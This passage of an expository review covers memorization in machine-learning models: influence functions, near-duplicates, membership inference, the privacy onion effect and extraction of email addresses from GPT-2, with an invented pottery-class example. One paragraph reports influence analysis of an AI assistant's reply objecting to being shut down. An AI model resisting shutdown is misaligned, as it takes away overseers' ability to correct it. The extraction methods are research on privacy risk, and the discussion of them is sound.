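Zhang and colleagues also counted near-duplicates and found at least one for about 38,000 of the 2.01 million RealNews documents. Among these documents, the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and the memorization score was −0.39. Part of this correlation comes from how the score is calculated, since a model trained without one copy had often been trained on another. Documents with many near-duplicates also tend to be templates, which are easy to predict anyway. The correlation therefore does not establish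 how much adding near-duplicates of a particular document would lower its score.

Most held-out documents received almost no influence from any single training document, though a few had one or several strong influences. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues published, influence fell quickly as the resemblance weakened:

| Relation between the training text and the held-out text | Influence |
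|---|---|
| Identical article at a slightly different address | 0.378 |
| Almost identical news report on another website | 0.121 |
| Same hockey game, slightly different wording | 0.067 |
| Same product recall, one report far more detailed | 0.036 |

Pairs of texts with an influence value below 0.02 had no apparent relationship, but close resemblance did not guarantee high influence. Templated articles had little influence on one another because so many similar articles shared the template. Training documents with the highest memorization scores tended to have less influence than those with middling scores, perhaps because text such as a garbled table contains nothing that helps the model with other text.

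These models were tiny by current standards, and Zhang and colleagues mostly found influence between texts that shared wording. They suspected that models with a better grasp of language would show strong influence between texts that share a meaning but few words. Training hundreds of large models to check this would have been far too expensive.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions avoid the retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. Training adjusts a model's weights θ to reduce its loss L, a measure of how badly it predicts the training data. The influence of a training text z on some measurable output f, such as the log-probability of a particular completion, is

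influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here ∇ denotes a gradient, a list of how quickly a quantity changes as each weight changes. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in every direction. The formula is easiest to follow from right to left:

- −∇L(z, θ) is the direction in which the weights would move to fit z better.
- H⁻¹ turns this push into an actual shift. Where the loss curves steeply, moving the weights would soon spoil the fit to other training data, so the shift is small. Where the loss is flat, the shift is large.
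- ∇f(θ) converts the shift into a change in the output.

Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the estimated effect of adding one more copy of z, and reversing the sign gives the estimated effect of removing one. Neighbors affect this estimate through H: near-duplicates of z make the loss curve more sharply in the direction in which z pushes the parameters, so each of them has a smaller estimated influence.

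The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, which rules out an exact calculation for a large model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, replaced it with the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, which treats the model's outputs as if they changed in a straight line with the weights. They also added a damping term λ, which keeps the matrix invertible:

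influence of z on f ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here I is the identity matrix. G is as large as H, so they approximated it with EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix would have a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates it from two matrices of a million entries each, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the estimated curvature in each direction. Researchers need to do this only once per model and can then reuse the result for any number of the model's outputs.

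Grosse and colleagues applied the method to four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters, and searched at least 10 million training sequences for most of their analyses. An influence of 1 would mean that one more copy of a sequence makes the whole completion about 2.7 times as likely. None of the eight outputs they plotted had a sequence with an influence above 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12 to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. Many texts seem to have contributed to each of these outputs. This is compatible with the single-partner images that Feldman and Zhang found, because they were searching for rare cases, whereas Grosse and colleagues mostly studied ordinary facts and typical AI assistant responses.

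The larger models showed influence between texts with little wording in common. For a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down, the 20 most influential sequences in the smallest model shared short strings of words with the reply but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. One was a news article about a governing coalition with "no right to continue existing". In the largest model, the top sequences included a scene from a novel about the computer Hal and a story about a man close to death in a desert. So for a large model, the neighbors of a rare behavior may include texts that a search for similar wording would miss.

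A training sequence had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion, and reversing that order brought the influence close to zero. If this holds for Marlow's address, a staff list that gives each address before the name would do little to help a model produce the address from the name.

### What influence functions actually estimate

Researchers disagree about whether these estimates match the effect of retraining. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared estimates with retraining on several datasets, starting with small networks that classify 150 iris flowers. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removing training examples was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 when they widened the network from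 8 units to 50, and it fell again in deeper networks. On ImageNet, even the effect of retraining with one image removed was too noisy to serve as a reliable standard.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. They argued that the checking procedure may cause much of the apparent fragility. It removes an example and resumes training from the finished model, which can move the network to a different solution and so change the loss for reasons unrelated to the missing example. Their results are less reassuring for large models, because in their own tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the estimates correlated significantly with retraining only for one small network.

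Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offered a more useful answer by splitting the mismatch into five parts. Three of them dominated:

- A network that starts again from scratch can end up in a different solution, while the formula considers only small changes to the existing one.
- The damping term keeps the estimated weights close to the original weights.
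- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so further training changes the model whether or not an example is missing.

The other two parts, from the straight-line approximation and the inexact matrix calculation, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions estimate a quantity they named the proximal Bregman response function, rather than the effect of retraining. This function describes what happens if someone adjusts the finished model to fit one example less well, while penalizing any change to its weights or to its predictions on the training data. Across five networks trained on MNIST, the estimates had correlations of between 0.81 and 0.99 with this quantity, compared with −0.55 to 0.45 for retraining from scratch.

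This means influence functions are still useful for some purposes, such as finding mislabeled examples, but are a weaker measure of memorization. The memorization score compares a model with others that never saw the example, whereas the formula compares a model with a slightly adjusted copy of itself. Grosse and colleagues checked their large-scale estimates against the adjusted copy, not against retraining. They also expected the method to miss changes that reorganize a network's internal representations during training.

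Work from 2026 still gives reason to doubt influence functions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that their original form performs poorly in practice and presents the reformulation by Bae and colleagues as a response. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effect of filtering or reweighting the data. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested whether influence functions find the training texts that have a chosen property. The texts they found were relevant on average but did not always have the property, and the results varied with the property, the model size and the version of the method. A text can rank highly because it shares a different feature with the output, one that often occurs alongside the property.

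Retraining remains the more reliable standard, but it takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its influence estimates by retraining. *SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), a survey of memorization research, recommended retraining for anyone with enough compute, and the newer results support that advice.

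### Removal tests in language tasks

An unreliable estimate can still be good enough to rank examples, and retraining can check the ranking. In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) took this approach with a small language model on three tasks: judging whether a movie review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. They used an influence function to estimate each example's influence on itself, removed the examples with the highest values, and retrained the model five times.

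On all three tasks, removing the most memorized examples hurt accuracy more than removing the same number at random. For the movie reviews, removing the top 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The result extends the ImageNet finding to text, although the effects are small and the models had already been trained on general text, which may have covered many rare cases.

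The examples with the highest scores were also unusual. In the most memorized tenth of the negative reviews, 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23% in all negative reviews and 15% in the least memorized tenth. Zheng and Jiang then divided each score among the words of the review. The words that contributed most tended to point to the wrong answer, such as "tremendous promise" in a negative review. In the sentence task, one of the most memorized examples depended on treating a keyboard as a piano, a pairing that occurred only twice in the training data.

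This finding makes it harder to judge added data by the score. The model has to memorize such a review because its neighbors follow the opposite rule. Suppose that models trained without the review classify it correctly 30% of the time and models trained with it do so 95% of the time. If a developer adds misleading neighbors that lower the first figure to 10% without changing the second, the score rises from 0.65 to 0.85, even though models trained with the review give the memorized answer no more often than before.

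### A cheaper metric that needs one model

Tiwari and colleagues, whose 2026 metric separates memorized sequences from common ones, avoid both retraining and gradients. They split a training sequence into a prefix p and a suffix s, and count it as memorized if the model passes two tests:

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The first test requires the prefix to make the suffix reasonably likely. The second divides that probability by P(s), the average probability of the suffix after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. They used 5,000 prefixes at a time to estimate P(s). A stock phrase is fairly likely after many prefixes, so its ratio is low. They set the cutoff n using phrases that any model can easily predict, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration".

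To check the metric, they chose 50 Wikipedia passages and retrained a small model without each one. The ratio correlated with the memorization score at 0.71, so it is a reasonable way to rank passages but not a replacement for the score. They also tested older public models with up to 13 billion parameters. Between 55 and 90% of the sequences that would count as memorized under a simple extraction test failed the second test. The share that passed generally fell as the models grew, which suggests that larger models reproduce more training text by predicting it from common patterns.

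With ten near-duplicates, the pottery sentence has a memorization score close to zero. The metric would still flag the leak, because random prefixes would almost never lead to Marlow's address and the ratio would be very high. It would also flag an address that the model had inferred from Kiln Street's rule, since it doesn't measure which texts the model learned an answer from or whether the model inferred it.

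Tiwari and colleagues also inserted a target sequence into a set of 1,000 documents in seven mixtures of exact copies and loose near-duplicates, ranging from 180 near-duplicates with no exact copies to 60 exact copies with no near-duplicates. The memorization score rose as exact copies replaced near-duplicates. Because both numbers changed together, the experiment does not isolate the effect of near-duplicates at a fixed number of exact copies.

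### From one neighbor to a large batch

A training example has positive influence on a prediction if it currently supports it, and negative influence if it works against it. A developer could use influence estimates to choose candidates for a batch of contrasting examples. Predicting the whole batch's effect is much harder, because the effects of individual examples do not simply add up.

For example, removing either the pottery sentence or any one of its ten near-duplicates lowers the chance of seeing Marlow's address by about 0.01, so the eleven individual influences add up to roughly 0.11. Removing all eleven texts lowers the chance from 95% to 2%, a drop of 0.93. Individual influences can also understate the group's effect when a model needs many examples to discover a rule, as with the portal numbers for job applicants. Each of the first few examples may have almost no influence, while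 a large batch changes the model's behavior completely.

Influence functions are also less reliable for batches of examples, because they extrapolate linearly from the model's current weights. When Bae and colleagues removed larger shares of the training data, the error from this linear approximation rose sharply, and so did the gap between continuing to train the finished model and retraining from scratch. Adding thousands of neighbors could likewise move the weights so far that the original gradients no longer predict the effect.

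The subset estimator does not assume linearity, but it can only score data that some of its models have trained on. Measuring a new batch requires training new models, some with the whole batch and some without it. A full comparison needs four groups of models: those trained with neither the rare example nor the batch, with only the rare example, with only the batch, and with both. Comparing the models trained with both to those trained with only the batch gives the rare example's memorization score in the presence of the batch. Comparing the models trained with both to those trained with neither tests for suppression.

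The order of training also matters. Subset experiments usually train models on shuffled data, so their scores apply to neighbors mixed in with the rare example. If a developer plans to add the batch of neighbors after the model has learned the rare example, the experiment has to use that order.

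## Near-duplicates lower the memorization score while making text easier to extract

In the invented example of the pottery sentence, adding ten near-duplicates cut the sentence's memorization score to almost zero, but the model produced the address more often. Several groups have measured this effect in fairly small language models. One group also found that near-duplicates can let a model complete a text that researchers have deleted from its training data.

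### Masking in a toy model

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that each copy of a text, exact or slightly altered, gives a model an independent 0.6 chance of reproducing it, and that a model with no copies never does. A model trained on c copies then reproduces the text with probability 1 − 0.4^c. If k near-duplicates are always in the training set, the original's score is

score = (1 − 0.4^(k+1)) − (1 − 0.4^k) = 0.6 × 0.4^k

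| Near-duplicates (k) | Reproduction with the original | Reproduction without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.015 |

With four near-duplicates, the model reproduces the text 99% of the time, but the score is a fortieth of the unique text's score because the near-duplicates mask the original's contribution. The masking is weaker with the subset-training estimator. If each near-duplicate is in a random half of the training sets, the score is 0.6 × 0.7^4, or about 0.14.

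Masking also depends on each additional copy having less effect than the one before. Suppose instead that a model reproduces a text only after training on five copies. A unique text then scores 0, while a text with exactly four near-duplicates scores 1, because the original is the fifth copy. Near-duplicates can therefore raise or lower the score, and the direction may depend on how the experiment measures success.

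### The full pattern of influence

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, tested for masking directly. They included 1,000 question-and-answer records once each. For another 100 questions, they included the real answer and four near-duplicates, each with one random token replaced. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo 1.3B, an older open model, each on a random half of these 1,500 records. This let them measure each record's influence on itself and on every other record.

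They measured three things:

- Self-influence, the memorization score, is here the average drop in a model's loss on a record when the record is in its training set. Because it is a difference in loss and not in accuracy, it can exceed 1.
- BLEU measures extraction. It compares the answer the model writes under greedy decoding with the real answer, and runs from 0 to 1 according to how many short word sequences they share.
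- The top-1 influence margin is the largest influence on a record divided by the second largest. A high margin means that the model's prediction depends mainly on one training record.

| Average for | Self-influence | BLEU | Top-1 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique records | 1.410 | 0.070 | 9.1 |
| Records with near-duplicates | 0.495 | 0.363 | 1.3 |

Self-influence fell by almost two thirds while extraction rose fivefold. The rise in extraction is unsurprising, since five versions of an answer provide five times as much training on it. But ranking these records by self-influence would have put the most extractable ones at the bottom. The real drop in self-influence may be even larger, because the random halves also left out some of the other versions.

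The choice of measure also matters here. Unique records had an average BLEU score of only 0.070, and in an example that Meeus and colleagues published, the model's answer to a question outside the training set scored 0.062. Training on a record once per pass evidently made its answer much more probable, but seldom probable enough for the model to write it out. Calculating self-influence from BLEU instead of loss might have given unique records scores close to zero and records with near-duplicates higher scores, as in the five-copy example.

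The margin avoids part of this problem because it falls when several records share the influence, however large that influence is. To test whether the margin could find near-duplicates that nobody had planted, the team trained 1,000 image classifiers using 20,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Among the images with above-median self-influence, they picked the six with the lowest margins. For each of the six, the other image with the most influence on it was a visible near-duplicate. In the most extreme case, the image's influence on itself was 0.6680 and its near-duplicate's influence on it was 0.6681. These six hand-checked cases don't show how many near-duplicates the margin would miss, and calculating the margin takes as many training runs as calculating the score.

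### Memory assembled from altered copies

*Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) examines how much a copy can differ from the original and still reinforce a model's memorization of it. The question arose from copyright traps, which are unusual passages that publishers hide in their web pages to test later whether a model trained on them. A trap must appear many times to leave a detectable trace, but developers routinely delete repeated text from their training data. Altered copies might survive the deletion, but they would work as a trap only if training on one copy still reinforced memorization of the others.

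The researchers used a language model to generate 100 traps of 100 tokens each. They made nine altered versions of each trap by replacing the tokens at some random positions, choosing each replacement from 50 plausible candidates supplied by a second model trained to fill gaps in text. They scattered each trap and its nine versions through its own public-domain book and fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter model CroissantLLM on the 100 books for one pass. They then ran a membership inference attack on the original traps, comparing them with 100 traps that were not in the training data. The attack's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random trap from the training data above a random trap that wasn't in it, so guessing gives 0.5.

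| Training data for each trap | AUC | Longest run of tokens that two versions share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 exact copies | 0.90 | 100 |
| Original and 9 versions, 1 token replaced | 0.89 | 91 |
| 4 replaced | 0.87 | 61 |
| 8 replaced | 0.84 | 42 |
| 16 replaced | 0.78 | 26 |
| 32 replaced | 0.68 | 14 |
| 1 copy | 0.59 | n/a |

The altered copies made the original easier to detect than a single copy did, even with a third of their tokens replaced. Many developers delete any stretch of 50 or more tokens that occurs twice, but altered copies can escape this filter. Four replacements spread evenly across the trap cut the longest shared run to about 41 tokens, and detection had an AUC of 0.86.

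In a larger study, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, used four models with one to three billion parameters: GPT-Neo 1.3B, Google's Gemma-2B, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. They also replaced the raw AUC with a measure that is easier to compare across models. They first found how many exact copies, ν, would make the attack as successful as the original and its nine altered versions did. The value of one altered version, as a fraction of an exact copy, is then

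ρ = (ν − 1) / 9

In one run with ten tokens replaced, the ten texts were equivalent to 6.36 exact copies, which gives a ρ of 0.60. The average ρ for ten replacements was between 0.60 and 0.65 in all four models. With half the tokens replaced, it was still between 0.13 and 0.19.

The models also connected fragments across gaps. When Shilov and colleagues cut a 100-token text into 20-token pieces and put ten random tokens between neighboring pieces, each altered version was worth 0.70 of an exact copy. The same pieces scattered separately through the training data were worth only 0.48, so the models had learned something about how the pieces fit together. Reordering tokens lowered ρ more than inserting gaps did, to about 0.53 when only a tenth of the token pairs had their relative order reversed.

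### Shared wording matters more than shared meaning

A developer might paraphrase a sensitive text, hoping the model will learn its meaning without retaining its exact words. The 2026 study tested this indirectly by having three models paraphrase each text nine times and training GPT-Neo 1.3B on the paraphrases and the original. The table compares these paraphrases with copies in which random words replaced some tokens, often leaving nonsense.

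| Altered versions | ρ | Four-token sequences shared with the original (out of 97) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 random replacements | 0.54 | 65 |
| 25 random replacements | 0.29 | 33 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o | 0.34 | 29 |
| Paraphrases by Mistral-7B | 0.21 | 16 |
| Paraphrases by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 | 8 |

Paraphrases reinforced the original less than lightly garbled copies did, and their effect grew as they kept more of its wording. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory depends mainly on shared tokens, but their figures don't rule out some role for meaning. GPT-4o's paraphrases shared slightly fewer four-token sequences with the original than copies with 25 random replacements did, yet they were worth slightly more. Copies with ten plausible replacements were also worth more than copies with ten random ones (0.65 against 0.54).

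Larger models may behave differently, as Shilov and colleagues acknowledge. The influence estimates of Grosse and colleagues give a reason to expect this, because in their largest model, texts with few words in common could still influence the same output. But every paraphrase tested reinforced the original to some degree, so these experiments give a developer no reason to expect that adding paraphrases would displace a memorized text.

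### Detection survives alteration better than extraction does

The 2026 study also measured extraction by giving each model the first 50 tokens of a text and comparing its continuation with the real one, again using BLEU.

| Training data for each text | BLEU, GPT-Neo 1.3B | BLEU, GPT-Neo 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 exact copies | 0.175 | 0.308 |
| Original and 9 versions, 1 token replaced | 0.149 | 0.276 |
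| 10 replaced | 0.108 | 0.170 |
| 20 replaced | 0.096 | 0.111 |
| 50 replaced | 0.062 | 0.073 |
| 1 copy | 0.062 | 0.059 |

Altered copies made extraction easier, but the effect shrank quickly as the copies were altered more. In the smaller model, adding nine exact copies to a single copy raised BLEU by 0.113, while adding nine versions with ten replacements raised it by 0.046, or about 40% as much. On the same texts, the altered versions produced almost 90% of the gain in the membership attack's AUC that exact copies did. Part of the difference between these percentages arises because AUC cannot exceed 1 and was already close to it with ten exact copies. Still, a ρ of 0.65 does not mean that an altered copy adds 65% as much to the risk of extraction as an exact copy. Even with ten exact copies, the models reproduced the rest of the text word for word in only four or five cases out of 100.

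Some texts have many near-duplicates in real training data. Shilov and colleagues searched part of SlimPajama, a public dataset of 627 billion tokens from which its creators had already removed near-identical documents. They estimated that a 100-token passage with 1,000 exact copies also had about 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 token edits. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ only in the name and a few facts. The researchers chose passages with many exact repeats and did not expect a random passage to have many near-duplicates. Near-duplicates of a rare example are more likely to come from a developer who adds them.

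### Completing a text after its removal

Deleting a text from the training data may achieve little if near-duplicates contain most of it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for about 150,000 documents. The researchers deleted every exact occurrence of these 50-token passages, about 0.05% of the data, and trained a new model on the rest.

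The new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word. Liu and colleagues searched the original data for texts similar to a few of them, chosen at random, and found near-duplicates every time. Their published examples suggest two ways in which neighbors made the completions possible:

- Some passages were common quotations. One began with a page heading and continued with a standard definition of dyslexia. The filter deleted only matches of all 50 tokens, heading included, so a page that gave the same definition under a different heading would survive.
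- Others came from templates. A genealogy site asks the same questions about the origin and coat of arms of every family it lists. The deleted page about the McSweeneys was unique, but the pages about other families taught the model the template, and the prompt supplied the name.

The first kind is effectively a leftover copy. The second is closer to ordinary generalization, and it would be odd to say the model had memorized the McSweeney page.

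Stricter filters removed more of both. When the researchers deleted every passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target, the new model completed only about 1% of the targets, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. That filter also deleted 31% of all training tokens, so some of the drop may come from training on less data. A filter for exact matches would miss the near-duplicate of the pottery sentence that begins "To join the pottery class", but a five-token filter would probably catch it, because the address alone is probably longer than five tokens.

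Most of the texts in this experiment were not rare. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the exact-removal design with OLMo-2-1B, notes that the passages its model could complete were often software licenses and other boilerplate. So the 40% figure does not predict how often a model could still produce a deleted text that had appeared only once. But it confirms that a model retrained without a text is a poor standard for judging suppression if near-duplicates remain in its training data.

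Liu and colleagues then used altered copies to teach models new texts. They chose three recent passages of about 250 tokens, including a newspaper article and a blog post, and made up to 2,000 altered versions of each. The most effective method replaced random tokens with noise, at different positions in each version. They fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on these versions. Even with half of the tokens replaced, the smallest model learned to complete its passage exactly. This probably worked because the errors were random. At any position, half of the versions had the correct token and the rest had different wrong ones, so the correct token was by far the most common. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu's majority vote over noisy copies recovers a hidden pattern for the same reason.

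Cutting the passage into overlapping 25-token pieces surrounded by noise mostly failed to make models complete it, although some did with 100-token pieces. Completion generally improved with model size, which is a reason to expect the effect to persist in much larger models.

### Neighbors that agree with the text

The near-duplicates in all these experiments repeated the original's content with scattered errors that rarely agreed with one another, so no alternative competed consistently with the original wording. In one variation, Shilov and colleagues altered the same positions in all nine versions of a text, which made little difference, but the replacement tokens still varied from version to version. Nobody gave every version the same wrong token in the same place.

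That case would be closer to what a developer might try. Suppose someone adds nine notices that repeat the pottery sentence but all give the same false address for Marlow. They would reinforce the rest of the sentence but contradict the real address. A loss or BLEU score computed over the whole sentence would mostly reflect the shared wording, and could improve even if the real address became less likely.

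In the experiment by Meeus and colleagues, a model trained on all five versions of an answer was asked where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from. It reproduced most of the answer, including a long passage about rejected alternatives, and its BLEU score was 0.50, far above that of a typical unique record. But it got wrong the parts most like an email address, which are the person's name and the date. In the real answer, the name came from a fish wholesaler named Lee Lantz in 1977, while the model's output had a John L. L. Smith in the 1960s.

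Meeus, Shilov and their colleagues started with ordinary pretrained models and mixed the originals and near-duplicates into the same training run, so their results also do not settle what happens when a developer adds near-duplicates months after a model first learned the text. To find out whether the later near-duplicates had displaced Marlow's address, the developer would need to measure the probability of the address itself, not of the whole sentence.

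## Adding or removing similar records changes which others can be extracted

A near-duplicate of the pottery sentence makes Marlow's address easier to extract, as expected, because it contains the address. Adding or deleting records like Tom Cole's delivery notice, which does not contain her address, can also change whether a model gives it out, and the direction is hard to predict. In image classifiers, deleting the most exposed examples left others more exposed. In language models, adding email addresses and deleting them each caused the models to output addresses that had not appeared before.

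### Removing the most exposed images

In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a developer deletes the training examples most at risk. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with 50,000 small training photographs, and measured risk by membership inference. In their attack, the attacker trains many models, each on a random half of the images, and records how far each model's score for its top class exceeds its score for the runner-up on a given image. The attacker fits one bell curve to the gaps from models trained with that image and another to the gaps from models trained without it. To infer whether a new model was trained on the image, the attacker checks which curve better fits the new model's gap.

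The researchers trained 200,000 models to score every image, removed the 5,000 most exposed ones, and started again with the remaining 45,000. Most of the removed images were atypical, and some were mislabeled. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for an attack strict enough to wrongly flag only one unseen image in 10,000. The counts follow from the percentages because each model trains on half of the available images.

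| Images under attack | Share of training images detected | Detected per model |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 1.5% | 375 of 25,000 |
| The 45,000 least exposed, with the other 5,000 still in the dataset | 0.1% | about 22 of 22,500 |
| The same 45,000, after removing the other 5,000 and retraining | 0.6% | 135 of 22,500 |

Nearly all the detected images came from the exposed 5,000, so removing them should have cut the detection rate 15-fold. It fell only 2.5-fold because the remaining images became about six times as easy to detect. Carlini and colleagues named this the privacy onion effect, since removing one layer of exposed examples uncovers another.

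They compare it to a support vector machine, a classifier whose decision boundary depends only on the training examples closest to it. If someone deletes those examples, the next closest ones determine the boundary. Neural networks have no such explicit rule, so the comparison is only an intuition.

### Explanations that failed

Carlini and colleagues checked several simpler explanations on CIFAR-10:

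- **Noise in the scores.** Two separate sets of 100,000 models gave scores with a correlation of 0.9998, and agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images.
- **A smaller dataset.** Removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 least exposed, left the attack about as successful as before.
- **Removing too many at once.** Removing 100 images at a time, with new scores after each round, gave almost the same result.
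- **Duplicates.** The effect persisted after the researchers removed 5,275 duplicate images, although some images then became much easier to detect because their duplicates had masked them.

Another possible explanation was limited capacity. If a network has room to memorize only so many odd images, deleting some would free up space for others. The researchers tested this by replacing the deleted images with 5,000 randomly labeled images from CIFAR-100. A network can fit such images only by memorizing them, so they should have used up any space that the deletions had freed. But the attack on the other 45,000 images remained about as successful as it had been without the replacements. A developer therefore can't expect to protect a rare example by adding data that is merely strange and hard to learn.

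### A few neighbors provide much of the cover

The original outliers did protect other images from the attack, and Carlini and colleagues wanted to know which outliers protected a given image. For each pair of images, they measured the attack's accuracy on one across the models that happened to be trained without the other. High accuracy suggests that the missing image had been protecting the target. For each target, they then removed the 25 images whose absence gave the highest accuracy and retrained.

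The results below are attack advantages, which equal twice the attack's accuracy minus 1. Guessing gives 0, and a perfect attack gives 1. Each row is an average over ten target images.

| Target images | Advantage before | After removing 25 images | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Chosen at random | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Initially safe (advantage below 0.02) | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

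The second-layer images were those whose advantage rose most, from 0.42 to 0.80, when all 5,000 outliers were removed. Removing only 25 images reproduced more than half of that rise, so the protection comes mostly from nearby images. This also explains why the CIFAR-100 images did not help, since they were not close enough to anything in CIFAR-10.

The 0.22 figure is not typical, because the researchers selected the second-layer images for the size of the effect. The increase of 0.08 for random images is a better guide to what would happen to an ordinary image. But a low score now is little assurance that an image will stay safe, because the advantage reached 0.22 for some of the initially safe images.

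### Detection and reproduction can move separately

A membership attack succeeds when models trained with an example behave differently from models trained without it, so it has the same ambiguity as the memorization score. Deleting an image's neighbors can make the image's membership easier to detect simply because models trained without the image do worse on it, even if models trained with it give the memorized label no more often than before.

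The attack rates do not measure how much of the onion effect comes from this kind of change. They also do not show whether a stranger could extract an example, because the attacker must already have the example to run the attack. But the onion effect shows that an example's measured risk depends on the rest of the training set, and that deleting other people's data can raise that risk.

Carlini and colleagues left open whether a developer could protect an example by adding the right data, but they ruled out adding a copy of the example itself. If the copy is present only when the original is, the attacker has to distinguish models trained on two copies from models trained on none, which is easier than distinguishing one copy from none.

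### Adding more addresses

The email experiments of Borkar and colleagues measured extraction itself. To see how new records affect old ones, they shuffled their pool of Enron addresses and built ten training sets, containing 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the pool. Each set included all the addresses in the smaller ones. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-2-XL on each set for three passes, and then gave every model the same random web snippets to continue. At each step, the models drew the next token from the 40 most probable ones.

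The model trained on half of the addresses leaked 57 of them, while the model trained on all of them leaked 283, about five times as many. Addresses in the smaller sets also leaked more often when the model trained on more addresses. In the most extreme case, about 7.5 times as many addresses from the smallest set leaked when the model also trained on the other 90%.

Comparing each model with every model trained on a larger set of addresses gives 45 comparisons. In 41 of them, the addresses in the smaller set leaked more from the model that had also been trained on additional addresses. Borkar and colleagues report a probability of less than 1 in 100 million that this would happen by chance. The direction of the effect is convincing, but that probability is not, because the calculation treats the comparisons as independent when they involve only ten models and overlapping sets of addresses.

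It is less clear that the added addresses made the model remember any earlier one better. There are two other ways in which they could have increased the count:

- The prompts were random snippets, so an address could come out only if the model began to write an address at all. A model that has trained on ten times as many addresses will probably do this more often.
- Many workplace addresses follow a pattern, as Kiln Street's do, so a model with more examples can guess some addresses that it has not memorized.

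The researchers checked that the base model did not already produce the addresses, but this does not rule out guessing, because the base model had not yet learned the pattern from the other addresses. It would help to count how many real Enron addresses each model produced without having trained on them, a control like the one Cooper and colleagues used for Wikipedia passages.

How to fix the leak depends on which explanation is right. If the added addresses only make the model more likely to write addresses, Marlow's was already stored and the new data made it extractable. Training the model to write fewer addresses might then stop the leak, though it might only hide the address again. If the model is guessing the address from a pattern, deleting Marlow's own notice would not help much.

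### Deleting addresses as they come out

Borkar and colleagues also tried deleting addresses. They prompted a model with 25,000 fixed snippets using greedy decoding, removed every address it reproduced from the training data, and fine-tuned the base model again on what remained. The new model produced addresses that the old one had not. They repeated this until no more addresses came out, which took four rounds.

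Fine-tuning a model twice on identical data can give slightly different results because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. The researchers therefore trained five more models on the unchanged data as controls. In all five comparisons, the models retrained after deletions leaked more new addresses than the controls. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses had the same effect, so the deleted addresses did not have to be ones that had leaked. *What can we learn from Data Leakage and Unlearning for Law?* (2023), an earlier study of GPT-2, also reported that unlearning some data could harm privacy overall.

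Adding and deleting addresses both exposed others, which seems odd at first, but the two experiments counted different things. The first counted all the addresses a model produced, and the second looked for new ones. Over the four rounds of deletion, the number of addresses extracted with these prompts fell to zero, so deletion reduced leakage overall while shifting some of it to other people.

The newly exposed addresses were already near the threshold for extraction, since they were almost as predictable to the original model as the ones it produced. They may have stayed hidden because greedy decoding shows only the most probable of several plausible addresses. Once a developer deletes that address, the next most probable one can take its place. The final zero is also specific to greedy decoding. In other tests by the same group, random sampling extracted up to 800 times as many addresses.

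### Addresses that become extractable later

Developers often continue training a model on new data instead of starting again. Borkar and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning models on text with a steady supply of addresses and testing them after every tenth of a pass through the data. The models produced some addresses at the first checkpoint after training on them, which is immediate memorization. They produced others only at a later checkpoint, after a stretch of training that had not included those addresses. The researchers call this assisted memorization. It accounted for up to a third of the memorization they observed, and late in training it was more common than immediate memorization. It also occurred in the larger models Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, but there was less of it in the smaller versions of GPT-2.

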